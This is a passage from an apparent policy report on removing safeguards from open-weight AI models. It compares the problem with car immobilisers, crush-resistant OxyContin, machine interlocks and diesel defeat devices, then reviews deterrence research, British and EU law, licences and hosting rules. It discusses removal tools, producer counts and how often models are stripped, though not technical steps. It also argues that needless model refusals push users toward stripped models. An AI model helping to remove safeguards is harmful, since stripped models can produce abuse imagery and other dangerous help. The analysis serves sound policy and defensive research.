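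Hyundai and Kia introduced a software update in February 2023. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) used insurance data from 2023 and 2024 to compare updated cars with eligible cars without the update, adjusting for factors such as model, state and the driver's age. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. But they had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start.

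Owners chose whether to get the update, and those who did may also have parked more carefully, so the software may not explain the whole difference in thefts. Thefts of cars without the update also fell, particularly in late 2024. Thieves may have stopped trying to steal these makes, an effect known as diffusion, or the craze may have been fading anyway.

The videos resemble the removal tool that appeared in late 2025, because both let beginners do a job that had required skill. Protecting the cars helped even after the method was widely known. But car owners wanted the update, and even so, only 41% of eligible Hyundais had received it by December 2024. When someone removes a model's safeguards, the owner is also the attacker, and is much less likely than a car thief to be seen.

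### The painkiller that became harder to crush

OxyContin is a prescription opioid that releases a large dose slowly over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed or dissolved the pills to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped supplying the old one to pharmacies.

The new OxyContin pill succeeded at resisting tampering. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014, and although some people found ways around the new design, these took a lot of effort. Over the same four years, heroin deaths in the United States more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

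The new OxyContin pill was introduced across the whole country at once, so no region could serve as a comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand, since the new pill should have made the most difference where misuse was highest. Before 2010, heroin deaths had nearly the same level and trend in states with high and low misuse. Afterwards, they rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage point by which the new pill reduced misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people.

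Applied to the whole country, this estimate implies that the new pill may have caused up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. The pill had no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the changes in heroin and other opioid deaths largely offset each other.

Heroin use had begun to rise slightly before 2010, and states were introducing other opioid policies at the time. Alpert and colleagues tested some alternative explanations. Their result held when they left out Florida, which had cracked down on clinics that prescribed opioids too freely, and when they accounted for state programmes that monitor prescriptions. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not.

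Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* by looking for sudden changes in the trends. They found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began climbing the following month. Heroin deaths rose more where heroin and opioids were already easier to get. They estimated that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented.

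The longer-term results look even worse. According to Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, states with more OxyContin misuse before the reformulation later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine, and the move to illegal markets raised the overall overdose rate. Over a longer period, however, other differences between states, such as when fentanyl reached the local drug supply, have more time to affect the results. These studies may also miss a benefit. In an American Economic Association article, Alpert cautioned that the new pill might still reduce the number of people who start misusing opioids.

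Car thieves and OxyContin users both faced a product that had become harder to misuse, but they had different alternatives. Once most cars had immobilisers, a casual thief had few easy targets left and could stop stealing without much hardship. Many OxyContin users were addicted, and heroin was available and often cheaper. In a survey of 153 users, only 3% said they had stopped using drugs altogether after the change. A third had replaced OxyContin with another drug, usually heroin.

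Most advertised uses of stripped models are chat, fiction and sex, and few users, like the car thieves, would suffer much from going without. But like the opioid users, they have substitutes, and theirs are plentiful and free. Many people accepted the risks of moving to heroin only because they were addicted. Moving to another model takes only one download, so users don't need to be desperate to do it.

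The OxyContin case also shows that a substitute can be worse than the original. The same could happen if an AI developer made a mildly permissive model stricter. A novelist who was content with the old version might switch to a stripped model that refuses nothing, and perhaps recommend it to others. This is speculative, since nobody has tracked individual users through such a change. Still, judging a protection only by how many people misuse the protected model would be a mistake, because the new pill would count as a great success by that measure despite the harm from substitutes.

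Purdue had one advantage that no open-weight developer has. It could withdraw the old pills, and people soon used up what was left.

### Guards that get in the way

Immobilisers protect owners from thieves, but in a factory the person who disables a safeguard is often the one it protects. Many machines have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens a guard or door. Workers regularly bypass it to keep the machine running.

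In 2006 the federation of German accident insurers, then called HVBG, published *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a survey on tampering with machine guards. Its respondents, mostly people responsible for safety in metalworking firms, estimated that about 37% of the protective devices on machines were disabled permanently or some of the time. The respondents knew the workplaces, but inspectors did not count the devices, so the figure could be some way off. Still, tampering was clearly routine and not limited to a few reckless individuals.

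The reasons for bypassing guards were mostly practical. A guard might slow the work, block the view of the part or interrupt the machine too often. Some jobs, such as setting up the machine or finding a fault, were awkward or impossible with the guard closed. For example, a fitter can't watch a moving part to see why it jams if opening the door stops it. Disabling the interlock lets the fitter watch the part move, and the fitter has little reason to restore it if the fault is likely to come back.

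ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, requires designers to consider whether users will have a motive to defeat the interlock, and to remove or reduce that motive where they can. For example, a designer could reduce a fitter's motive by adding a setting that runs the machine slowly with the door open, but only while someone holds down a button. If a motive remains, the standard calls for physical obstacles, such as placing the switch out of reach or using a coded key that is hard to imitate.

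Like the fitter, a user who meets needless refusals has a legitimate job to do, and a safeguard designed for a different situation prevents them from doing it. Following the logic of ISO 14119, a developer would check which harmless requests its model refuses before making the refusals harder to remove.

The German survey only partly supports this. It recorded why people defeat guards, but did not test whether fewer would do so after a redesign. Workers and safety officers may also prefer blaming the machine to admitting haste or habit. Trials of whether fewer people remove a model's safeguards when it makes fewer needless refusals would be better evidence than an analogy with machine tools.

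Partial success is also less useful for AI models than for machine guards. A defeated guard mainly endangers the people who work at that machine, so a better design that persuades nine workers in ten to leave the guard alone prevents most of the injuries. Persuading nine in ten producers of stripped models to leave safeguards in place would achieve much less, because the remaining producers' models could still be redistributed. The benefit for AI would therefore come mainly from reducing the number of ordinary users who look for a stripped model, which would also shrink the audience for producers and redistributors.

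An employer can also catch some tampering by inspecting machines for disabled switches, but nobody routinely inspects a hobbyist's computer. Removing the motive to tamper therefore matters more for AI than in a factory.

### Diesel trucks and the sellers of defeat devices

Some owners of diesel pickup trucks disable the emissions controls to get more power, save fuel or avoid expensive repairs. They usually use parts or software made by others, which American regulators call defeat devices. In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that people had removed the controls from more than 550,000 trucks over about a decade, roughly 15% of the diesel pickups originally certified with them.

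The agency based its estimate on evidence from its civil enforcement cases, so it could easily have missed trucks altered with products from companies it had never investigated. The estimate is also a single total for the period, so it shows that tampering was common but not whether enforcement was reducing it.

US law prohibits tampering with vehicle emission controls, and also prohibits making, selling or installing defeat devices, which bypass or disable those controls. The EPA focused on companies rather than vehicle owners, and made aftermarket defeat devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. This was a sensible use of limited staff, because one company could supply thousands of owners and kept sales records that investigators could use.

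Federal policy has since become more lenient. In January 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard emissions monitors, although civil penalties remained possible. The EPA had already begun to address one of the owners' complaints. Trucks with these controls need a special exhaust fluid, and many lose power sharply when it runs out or when a sensor wrongly reports a problem. In August 2025 the agency urged manufacturers to change the software to give drivers more warning and more time for repairs.

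The software change follows the same reasoning as ISO 14119 by removing an annoyance while leaving the emissions control in place. If researchers can measure tampering before and after the two changes, they might eventually learn how much owners respond to annoyance and to the threat of prosecution. The effects would be difficult to separate, because the changes came within months of each other and push tampering in opposite directions.

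Makers of removal tools and large producers are roughly like the sellers of defeat devices, because a small number of them supply many others. But a company that sells truck parts has premises, stock and customers who pay by card, while a removal tool can be free and its developer may need only an account on a code-sharing site. The EPA's approach would fit businesses that sell access to stripped models better than it would fit hobbyists.

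Stopping a seller of truck parts also forces the next truck owner to find another supplier, but stopping a producer of stripped models leaves the models already published in use. Defeat software is more like a stripped model because people can copy it, but someone still has to install it on each truck.

### What a 72% reduction would mean for a model

If a device prevents 72% of the thefts of protected cars, 72% of the owners who would have lost their cars keep them. The same reduction means something different for an open AI model, because people can copy it.

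If 100 capable producers each had an independent 5% chance of removing a new model's safeguards and publishing the result, five stripped versions would appear on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A protection as effective as the Dutch immobiliser would cut each producer's chance by 72%, to 1.4%. The expected number of stripped versions would fall by the same proportion, to 1.4, but the chance of at least one would still be about 76%.

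The immobiliser studies also measured a protection that covered almost the whole market. The European rule applied to every new car, and unprotected cars gradually disappeared. GM acted alone at first, and thefts of Chryslers and Hondas rose. A single developer that protects its open-weight models is in a similar position, because people could switch to other developers' unprotected models.

Criminologists call such displacement benign when the new offence does less harm than the old one, as when a burglar turns to shoplifting. If a developer protected the most capable open-weight model well, and people who wanted help with a biological weapon had to use a much weaker one, the protection would have done some good even if the number of models stripped of safeguards stayed the same. The gain would depend on the capability gap between the protected model and the best unprotected alternative.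 Kimi K3.1 Pro had no such lead in hacking, because DeepSeek's model scored higher.

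## Research on the certainty and severity of punishment

Immobilisers and crush-resistant pills make an offence harder to commit, whereas a threat of punishment adds an expected penalty. In the decision rule, doubling the probability of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but criminologists have long believed that real offenders respond more to the probability. Much of the evidence supports them, though less clearly than people often suggest.

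### What the certainty principle claims

Nagin's *Deterrence* concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of the legal consequences. This is narrower than the popular claim that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, because almost all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance that police catch the offender, rather than the later steps of charging, conviction and sentencing. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises an earlier review by Nagin, adds that there is no evidence of greater deterrence when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely.

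Suppose police catch 5% of offenders, prosecutors charge half of those, and courts convict 80% of the people charged and jail half of the people convicted. An offender then has a 1% chance of going to jail. Catching twice as many offenders would raise this to 2%, and so would jailing everyone who is convicted. But catching twice as many also doubles the number of people arrested, who may lose a job or the respect of family and friends as a result. Nagin thinks these informal consequences may be far worse than the official penalty, which would help explain why apprehension matters so much.

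### Changes in policing

Cities with a lot of crime tend to hire more police, so a simple comparison of cities can make police appear to cause crime. Researchers avoid this problem by studying changes in policing that were not caused by the crime rate.

Nagin describes how German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force in September 1944. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but crimes such as fraud changed less, because preventing them depends less on visible police. A less drastic change in policing took place in Washington, D.C., where the terror alert level rose four times between March 2002 and July 2003. Each time, the police sent extra officers to the area around the National Mall, reportedly about 50% more. Crime there fell significantly during the alerts.

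Randomised trials give stronger evidence. "Hot spots" policing concentrates patrols on the few places with the most crime. In the first trial of this approach, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at randomly chosen hot spots, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with the other hot spots. Nagin also cites a review of nine evaluations of the approach, seven of which found significant reductions in crime.

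Police mostly seem to deter people by being present. Nagin calls officers who deter this way "sentinels", and finds little evidence that faster responses or better investigations lead to more arrests, partly because most offenders have left by the time anyone calls. Safeguard removal resembles fraud more than robbery in this respect, because it happens indoors, where police don't patrol.

### Longer sentences

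A longer prison sentence can reduce crime by deterring people or by keeping them locked up. To measure the effect of deterrence alone, researchers compare people who are free but would face different penalties for the same new crime.

Under California's 1994 "three strikes" law, someone with two convictions for serious or violent crimes faced at least 25 years to life for any further felony. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two such convictions with people who had twice been charged with such crimes but had once been convicted of something less serious. Which group a person ended up in often depended on luck, such as having a good lawyer or facing a weak witness. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reran the analysis for California and found about 15% fewer arrests a year in the group with two strikes. The original study also found a gap in Texas, which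 had a similar law, but not in Illinois or New York, which had no such law.

Fifteen per cent is a modest effect for a law that roughly quadrupled the expected sentence, from a little over 5 years to 22. Nagin notes that, by Helland and Tabarrok's own analysis, the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

A mass pardon in Italy seems to show a much stronger effect. In August 2006 the government released about 22,000 prisoners to relieve overcrowding, on condition that anyone who reoffended within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence on top of the new one. Someone who had served one year of a three-year sentence therefore faced two extra years for reoffending, while someone who had served two years of the same sentence faced only one. This difference depended on when they had entered prison. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova,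 2009) used such differences to study 25,814 people released under the pardon over seven months. Each extra month of threatened prison reduced the chance of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points, so an extra year would reduce it by about 1.9 points, from an average of roughly 11.5%. People with relatively long original sentences did not seem to be deterred.

But the people with more prison time to fear had also spent less time in prison. If prison makes people more likely to reoffend, a shorter stay could produce the same result without any deterrence. Roodman's best guess is that deterrence explains much of the effect, but the data cannot separate the two explanations. The threat was also unusually personal, since each person knew the particular suspended sentence they faced if they reoffended. When a legislature raises the maximum penalty for a whole class of offences, the threat to any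 one person is much vaguer.

Other studies found no effect. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when a young person turns 18, so if harsher penalties were a strong deterrent, serious offending should drop suddenly at that age. Lee and McCrary followed 64,073 young people with arrest records and found no significant drop. In 1950 Finland doubled its maximum sentence for drink-driving to four years, and in 1957 it raised the maximum to eight years for fatal accidents. The increases had no obvious effect on accidents. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the drink-driving researcher Ross, is that severity matters less when the chance of being caught is low.

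Elasticities allow a rough comparison. An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 1% increase in policing or in the threatened sentence reduces crime by about 0.5%. The figures below come from Roodman and from Drago and colleagues, except those for the patrol trial, which are calculated from its reported percentages.

| Evidence | What increased | Effect | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot spots trial | Patrols, by about 100% | 6% to 13% fewer calls about crime | −0.09 to −0.20 |
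| Survey of policing research | Police resources | Less crime | −0.35 |
| Three strikes | Expected sentence, by about 300% | About 15% fewer arrests | −0.12 |
| Italian pardon | Expected sentence, by about 37% on average | About 20% less reoffending | −0.74 |

The largest of these elasticities comes from a change in severity, and the three-strikes result falls within the range of the patrol trial, so these numbers don't show that certainty always has the bigger effect. The comparison is also rough, because doubling patrols doesn't double an offender's chance of being caught. The case for certainty rests more on the fact that studies of police presence nearly always find some deterrence, while studies of sentencing range from a substantial effect to none.

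The individual estimates are not very reliable either. Roodman obtained or reconstructed the data for eight studies of imprisonment and crime, found significant problems in seven, and substantially reinterpreted four.

Nagin attributes the mixed results on severity to diminishing returns. Introducing a short sentence where there was no penalty may deter people, but raising a sentence from 10 years to 15 adds little deterrence. If producers of stripped models expect no penalty at all, a modest penalty they believe they would face could therefore deter more of them than a longer maximum sentence.

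### Small penalties that follow quickly

A trial in New Jersey tested a credible threat of jail on 198 people who owed money to the courts and could afford to pay. All were on probation, meaning they lived in the community under supervision. Of those who received a formal notice threatening jail, 39% paid everything they owed, compared with 13% of those who received no notice. Adding community service and help finding work did not improve on the notice alone.

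Hawaii's HOPE programme applied a similar idea to drug use. Under ordinary probation, people knew the dates of their drug tests weeks in advance, and officers often let violations accumulate until a judge imposed a long prison term. In 2004 Judge Steven Alm began warning people in open court that every violation would lead to a few days in jail. They had to phone a hotline each weekday morning to learn whether they had a test that day. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) reported that new participants faced about six random tests a month, compared with one scheduled test under ordinary probation.

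Bulman reports in *Hawaii HOPE* that, in an early randomised trial, 13% of drug tests in the HOPE group were positive after one year, compared with 46% in the control group. The HOPE group also received about half as many days behind bars, even though each violation led to jail more quickly. Programmes based on or similar to HOPE soon spread to 28 states.

The federal government then funded a larger trial in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) describes it in detail. Another team tested a similar programme in Delaware. The table shows the share of each group with a new arrest or charge.

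| Trial | People | Follow-up | HOPE-style probation | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 493 | 12 months | 21% | 47% |
| Hawaii | 493 | 76 months | 42% | 47% |
| Four states | 1,504 | About 21 months | 40% | 44% |
| Delaware | 384 | 18 months | 53% | 56% |

The large gap in arrests in Hawaii had nearly closed by the later follow-up, partly because 35% of the control group eventually joined HOPE. The HOPE group still returned to prison half as often. The control group's arrest figure stayed at 47% for more than five years, when it should have risen as more people were arrested. The two follow-ups probably counted arrests differently, so the 12-month gap deserves some caution.

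Poor implementation doesn't explain the weak results in the four states. Lattimore and colleagues rated the implementation good to excellent, although the courts struggled to hold hearings within three days. They point out that ordinary probation already worked fairly well in some places, which left less room for improvement. Alm objected that HOPE had always combined sanctions with treatment and support, but the other sites offered treatment too. Hawken and Kleiman had warned that a less skilful copy might not work, and noted that Hawaii's probation officers were unusually well trained.

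Roodman thinks "no effect" is slightly too harsh, because people in the four HOPE programmes averaged 0.70 arrests each, compared with 0.83 for those on ordinary probation. Convictions didn't fall, however. Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024) combined 24 evaluations in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* and found a statistically significant but very small reduction in reoffending.

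HOPE had more effect on behaviour that officers could easily see. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), 30% of people in the four programmes missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44% on ordinary probation, and fewer of them failed to pay their fees. An officer always notices a missed visit, but the police may never find out who committed a burglary. Similarly, a hosting platform's penalties might reduce openly labelled uploads without reducing unlabelled or private ones.

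The programmes also recorded more violations than ordinary probation did, partly because they carried out more than five times as many drug tests. Similarly, if a platform started searching for stripped models, its count of violations could rise even while producers were publishing fewer of them.

### What people believe about the risk

A threat of punishment can influence only people who believe it, so researchers ask people how likely they think they are to be caught, then compare the answers with the offences they admit to or say they might commit. Nagin reports that people who think capture is likely tend to offend less. But someone who has offended many times without being caught may come to see the risk as low, so low estimates can be a result of offending as well as a cause.

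The main objection is that the perceived risk of punishment often does not closely track the actual risk. Pickett (2016) argues in *Arrested Development* that policing recommendations by Nagin, Solow and Lum are premature because their model does not fit the existing evidence on how people perceive sanctions.

People may not offend less even when they correctly see that jail has become more likely. In a national survey that Hjalmarsson analysed, young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they became legal adults, but there was no convincing change in the offences they reported. This fits Nagin's narrower principle, because turning 18 makes jail more likely after an arrest but doesn't make arrest more likely.

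Defenders of deterrence reply that people learn from experience. Their own arrest or a friend's can raise their estimate of the risk, and getting away with an offence can lower it. *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory* (Mears and Stafford, 2025) treats direct and second-hand experience as important extensions of the classical theory.

A deterrent can also weaken as people learn their actual chance of being caught. Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit for drivers in October 1967 amid heavy publicity, and deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell noticeably. Most of the gain disappeared within a few years. Ross argued that drivers had at first overestimated their chance of being caught and then discovered how low it was. In 1970 the police carried out only one breath test for every two million miles driven.

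Producers of stripped models could learn the same lesson faster, because they can see each other's work online. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a producer believes one release in ten leads to punishment, as firmly as if they had watched ten releases. After 90 more releases go unpunished, the estimate falls to 1 in 100. One well-publicised punishment then raises it to 2 in 101, but another 99 unpunished releases bring it back to 1 in 100. After the late-2025 tool appeared, 10a Labs recorded 338 original stripped models a month. At that rate, those 99 releases would take about nine days.

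A real producer would not follow every release and would probably remember one punishment better than 99 uploads that went unpunished, so the effect could last much longer than nine days. But an occasional prosecution is unlikely to keep the perceived risk high while hundreds of people visibly publish without consequences.

### What a deterrent against removal would need

Mears and Stafford argue that researchers still have no systematic account of when legal punishment deters, and that no consistent body of research shows that deterrence policies make society appreciably safer. No study has tested punishment for removing safeguards. But the successful deterrence programmes suggest that, at a minimum, someone must be able to detect the conduct and connect it to a person, and that person must hear about the threat of punishment before acting.

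| Conduct | Detection | Identifying the person | Delivering a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards on a private computer and keeping the model there | Very unlikely unless police seize the computer | Usually impossible | Only through general publicity |
| Publishing a stripped model under a pseudonym | Easy if its name or description advertises the removal | Possible if account records lead to a real name | A message to the account |
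| Selling access through a registered company | Easy | Easy | A letter to the company |

Almost nobody who removes safeguards in private is caught, so a harsher penalty would make little difference. Detecting more of these removals would mean monitoring what people do on their own computers, which would intrude mostly on people who have done nothing harmful.

Publication is easier to deter because the producer has to go through a platform. A check at upload could work a little like a police patrol, by making the risk visible before the offence. It would have to cover the model as well as its description, or producers could avoid it by dropping the word "uncensored". Identity checks could also expose producers to the informal consequences that Nagin emphasises, which they can now avoid by using a pseudonym.

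Because production is concentrated among a few people, it is also practical to warn them personally. In "focused deterrence", police and their partners identify the people behind a particular crime problem, tell them directly what will happen if it continues, and often offer help. Boston's Operation Ceasefire called gang members to meetings and warned them that after a shooting the whole gang would face every available legal penalty. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 controlled evaluations, found 23% less crime in the treated groups than in the comparison groups. Only nine of the evaluations were randomised, and Nagin notes that later studies of one well-known programme found smaller effects than the very large ones first reported.

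The 22 accounts that made 31% of original stripped models are an obvious group to warn. But a producer known only by a username can ignore the warning or open another account, whereas the police in Boston knew whom they were warning and could find them again.

Enforcers with limited time also have to decide which violations to focus on. Hawken and Kleiman describe a trap in which frequent violations overwhelm probation officers, so each violation carries little risk and people commit more of them. HOPE avoided this by starting with 35 people and growing to 1,500 over four years. A platform that could investigate ten stripped models a month, out of 338, would give each producer about a 3% chance of investigation. If it instead announced that it would investigate every stripped version of one highly capable model, and fewer than ten appeared each month, the chance for that model would be close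 to 100%. Many producers would probably move to other models, ideally less capable ones.

Punishment can also increase offending. *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, by van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero, identifies 13 ways punishment could affect offending, eight of which increase it. One danger is defiance. Mears and Stafford trace this idea to Sherman's theory that people may offend more when they see the punishing authority as illegitimate. The developer of the late-2025 tool, who objects on principle to companies restricting models, might well react this way.

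Even a successful deterrent would noticeably reduce the availability of a stripped model only if few people could produce it. Suppose only three producers have the skill and equipment to strip a very large model, and each has an independent 50% chance of doing so and publishing the result. The probability that a stripped version appears is then 88%. If personal warnings cut each producer's chance by 23%, to 38.5%, as in the average focused-deterrence programme, that probability falls to 77%. If a thousand people each had the same 50% chance of stripping and publishing a small model, the warnings would make no noticeable difference.

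## What laws, licences and platform rules forbid, and how often they are enforced

A warning to a producer is effective only if the producer has broken a rule that someone will enforce. Different rules apply to removing a model's safeguards, publishing the modified model, hosting it for others and using it to do harm. The table compares two new British offences with the EU AI Act, Europe's main law on artificial intelligence.

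| Act | British image-generator offences | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | A crime if it adapts a model for making child abuse images or fake intimate images | No general ban, and duties only after a significant change to the model |
| Publishing a stripped model | A crime to supply a model adapted for those purposes | The same test, plus a ban on supplying systems that are meant to make such images or foreseeably do so without adequate safeguards |
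| Hosting it | No offence if the host did not know and promptly removes it on finding out | The uploader, not the host, counts as the model's provider |
| Using it for harm | Other offences cover making the images | A ban on professional users making such images, alongside ordinary criminal law |

Both sets of rules concentrate on sexual images. Someone who strips a text model and uses it to write crime novels breaks neither.

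### Britain's offences for image generators

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess or supply one, and the maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so model weights count. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, models optimised to produce this material were not previously illegal. The official text marks the offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

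A second offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has applied since 29 June 2026. It covers making, adapting or supplying a generator of "purported intimate images", such as an app that produces fake nude pictures of real people. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists possession under both offences, but section 99 doesn't mention possession.

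Under section 99, the court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the model for that use. A model's name, description and sample pictures could therefore matter as much as its weights. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. Someone who had deliberately disabled the model's safeguards would struggle to prove that.

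The law is less clear about someone who removes the safety filter from a general image model to illustrate adult fiction. Prosecutors would have to show that the person adapted the model for use in creating the prohibited images, or for "facilitating" their creation. The courts will have to decide how broadly "facilitating" applies.

Redistributors could be at risk too, because supplying a prohibited model is an offence even if someone else made it. If the model generates child abuse material, they have a defence if they can prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. This defence is plausible for someone who automatically converts thousands of models of every kind, but less so if the model's name made its purpose clear.

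Hosting sites commit no offence under either provision if they did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly remove it or block access to it once they do. A separate offence, which the official text also marks as prospective, carries up to ten years in prison for anyone who runs or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation.

### How the EU treats people who modify models

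The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, mostly concerning documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, managing serious risks. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies another developer's model as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm across the EU). The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

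Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than the Commission's threshold of a third of what the original training used. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the amounts of text can be compared instead. In their longest attack on a filtered model, O'Brien and colleagues used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training. They would have needed over 600 times as much to reach a third. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original training took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, which is still far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

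However, the one-third figure is only indicative. Removing a very capable model's refusals could change its systemic risk considerably while using almost no computing power. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that modifiers become providers only above that threshold, but according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission could therefore try to treat the producer of a dangerous stripped model as a provider, but it would have to explain why it was departing from its own FAQ.

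It would also have to show that the producer supplied the model "in the course of a commercial activity". A free model can meet this condition. A start-up that sells access fits the description much better than a hobbyist does.

The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now, and may change its approach as the technology develops. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) refers to guidelines on general-purpose AI dated 18 July 2026. This may be a mistaken reference to the 2025 guidelines, but if the Commission did issue an update, the threshold could have changed.

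The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's risks. But safeguard removal is cheap, common and foreseeable, so a developer whose model poses systemic risk should arguably include it in its own risk assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the bans if the system is intended to produce such material, or if its design makes that outcome foreseeable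 and reproducible and there are no reasonable safety measures to prevent it.

The safety measures must take account of foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Altering a model's weights used to require expertise, so it would probably have counted as significant. If one command can do it, a court might or might not consider the change significant. If it did not, a developer that released an image model with an easily removed filter might be in breach.

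The ban applies to deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system professionally, only when they use a system for the purpose of generating the prohibited material. Under the amendment's explanatory text, they may expressly still use a poorly protected system for lawful purposes. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so private individuals have to be dealt with under ordinary criminal law.

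### The United States and China

American federal law also targets harmful use. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish fake intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whichever model produced them, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against critical harms, but the governor vetoed it. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that such duties fall hardest on open-weight developers, who can't see or control what people do with their models. De Gregorio also considers a requirement to prevent modification technically infeasible. That is a fair objection to requiring developers to guarantee safeguards, but not to requiring them to test safeguards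 before release.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a foreign hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a Chinese model such as Qwen. Another Chinese rule, in force since September 2025, forbids people to maliciously remove the labels that identify AI-generated content, or to supply tools for doing so. Labels are a different safeguard from refusals, but the rule is a precedent for penalising both the removal of a safeguard and the supply of tools for removing it.

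### What the licences allow

A developer can also forbid safeguard removal in the licence that accompanies a model. Practice varies among well-known families.

| Models | Licence | Removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, from version 3.2 | Meta's own licence and acceptable use policy | Forbidden |
| Gemma 3 | Google's own terms and prohibited use policy | Circumventing safety filters is forbidden |
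| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT, a standard open-source licence | Allowed |

Meta or Google could end a producer's licence or sue, but OpenAI and DeepSeek gave up that option by allowing any modification. A copyright claim would depend on whether copyright protects model weights, which is uncertain because a computer sets them during training. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, and someone who got the model from a redistributor may never have agreed to it. Victims of fraud or abuse are not parties to the licence, so they would normally need another basis for a claim.

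Google's terms don't seem to have deterred producers. Gemma's share of the repositories that Sokhansanj counted nearly tripled after March 2025, although the terms applied throughout. The rise may only reflect Gemma's growing popularity, but producers who feared the licence could have chosen from plenty of less restricted models.

EU law gives some developers a reason not to forbid the removal of safeguards. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from several documentation duties, but only if the licence lets anyone modify the model without restriction. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that limit use in dangerous areas, as well as identity checks before download. A developer could therefore probably forbid weapons development and keep the exemption, but might lose it by adding a blanket ban on removing refusals. Models with systemic risk don't qualify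 for the exemption, so these rules give developers of the most capable models no reason to avoid such a ban.

### What hosting sites tolerate

Hugging Face prohibits some content, including sexual material involving children. But users have openly advertised "uncensored" models in thousands of repositories there for years, so the company evidently doesn't treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

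Sites have restricted some models because of what they were trained to produce. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of a chatbot that its maker had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. A text model stripped of its safeguards has no single purpose of this kind, so it is harder to judge from its description.

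The second-largest redistributor may have been another target, but its disappearance from Hugging Face doesn't show whether the site or the owner closed the account.

### The enforcement record

The most specific laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. By early December 2026, the British offence on intimate-image generators had applied for five months and the EU bans for three days. The Home Office did not publish its guidance for police on the British offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), until 15 October.

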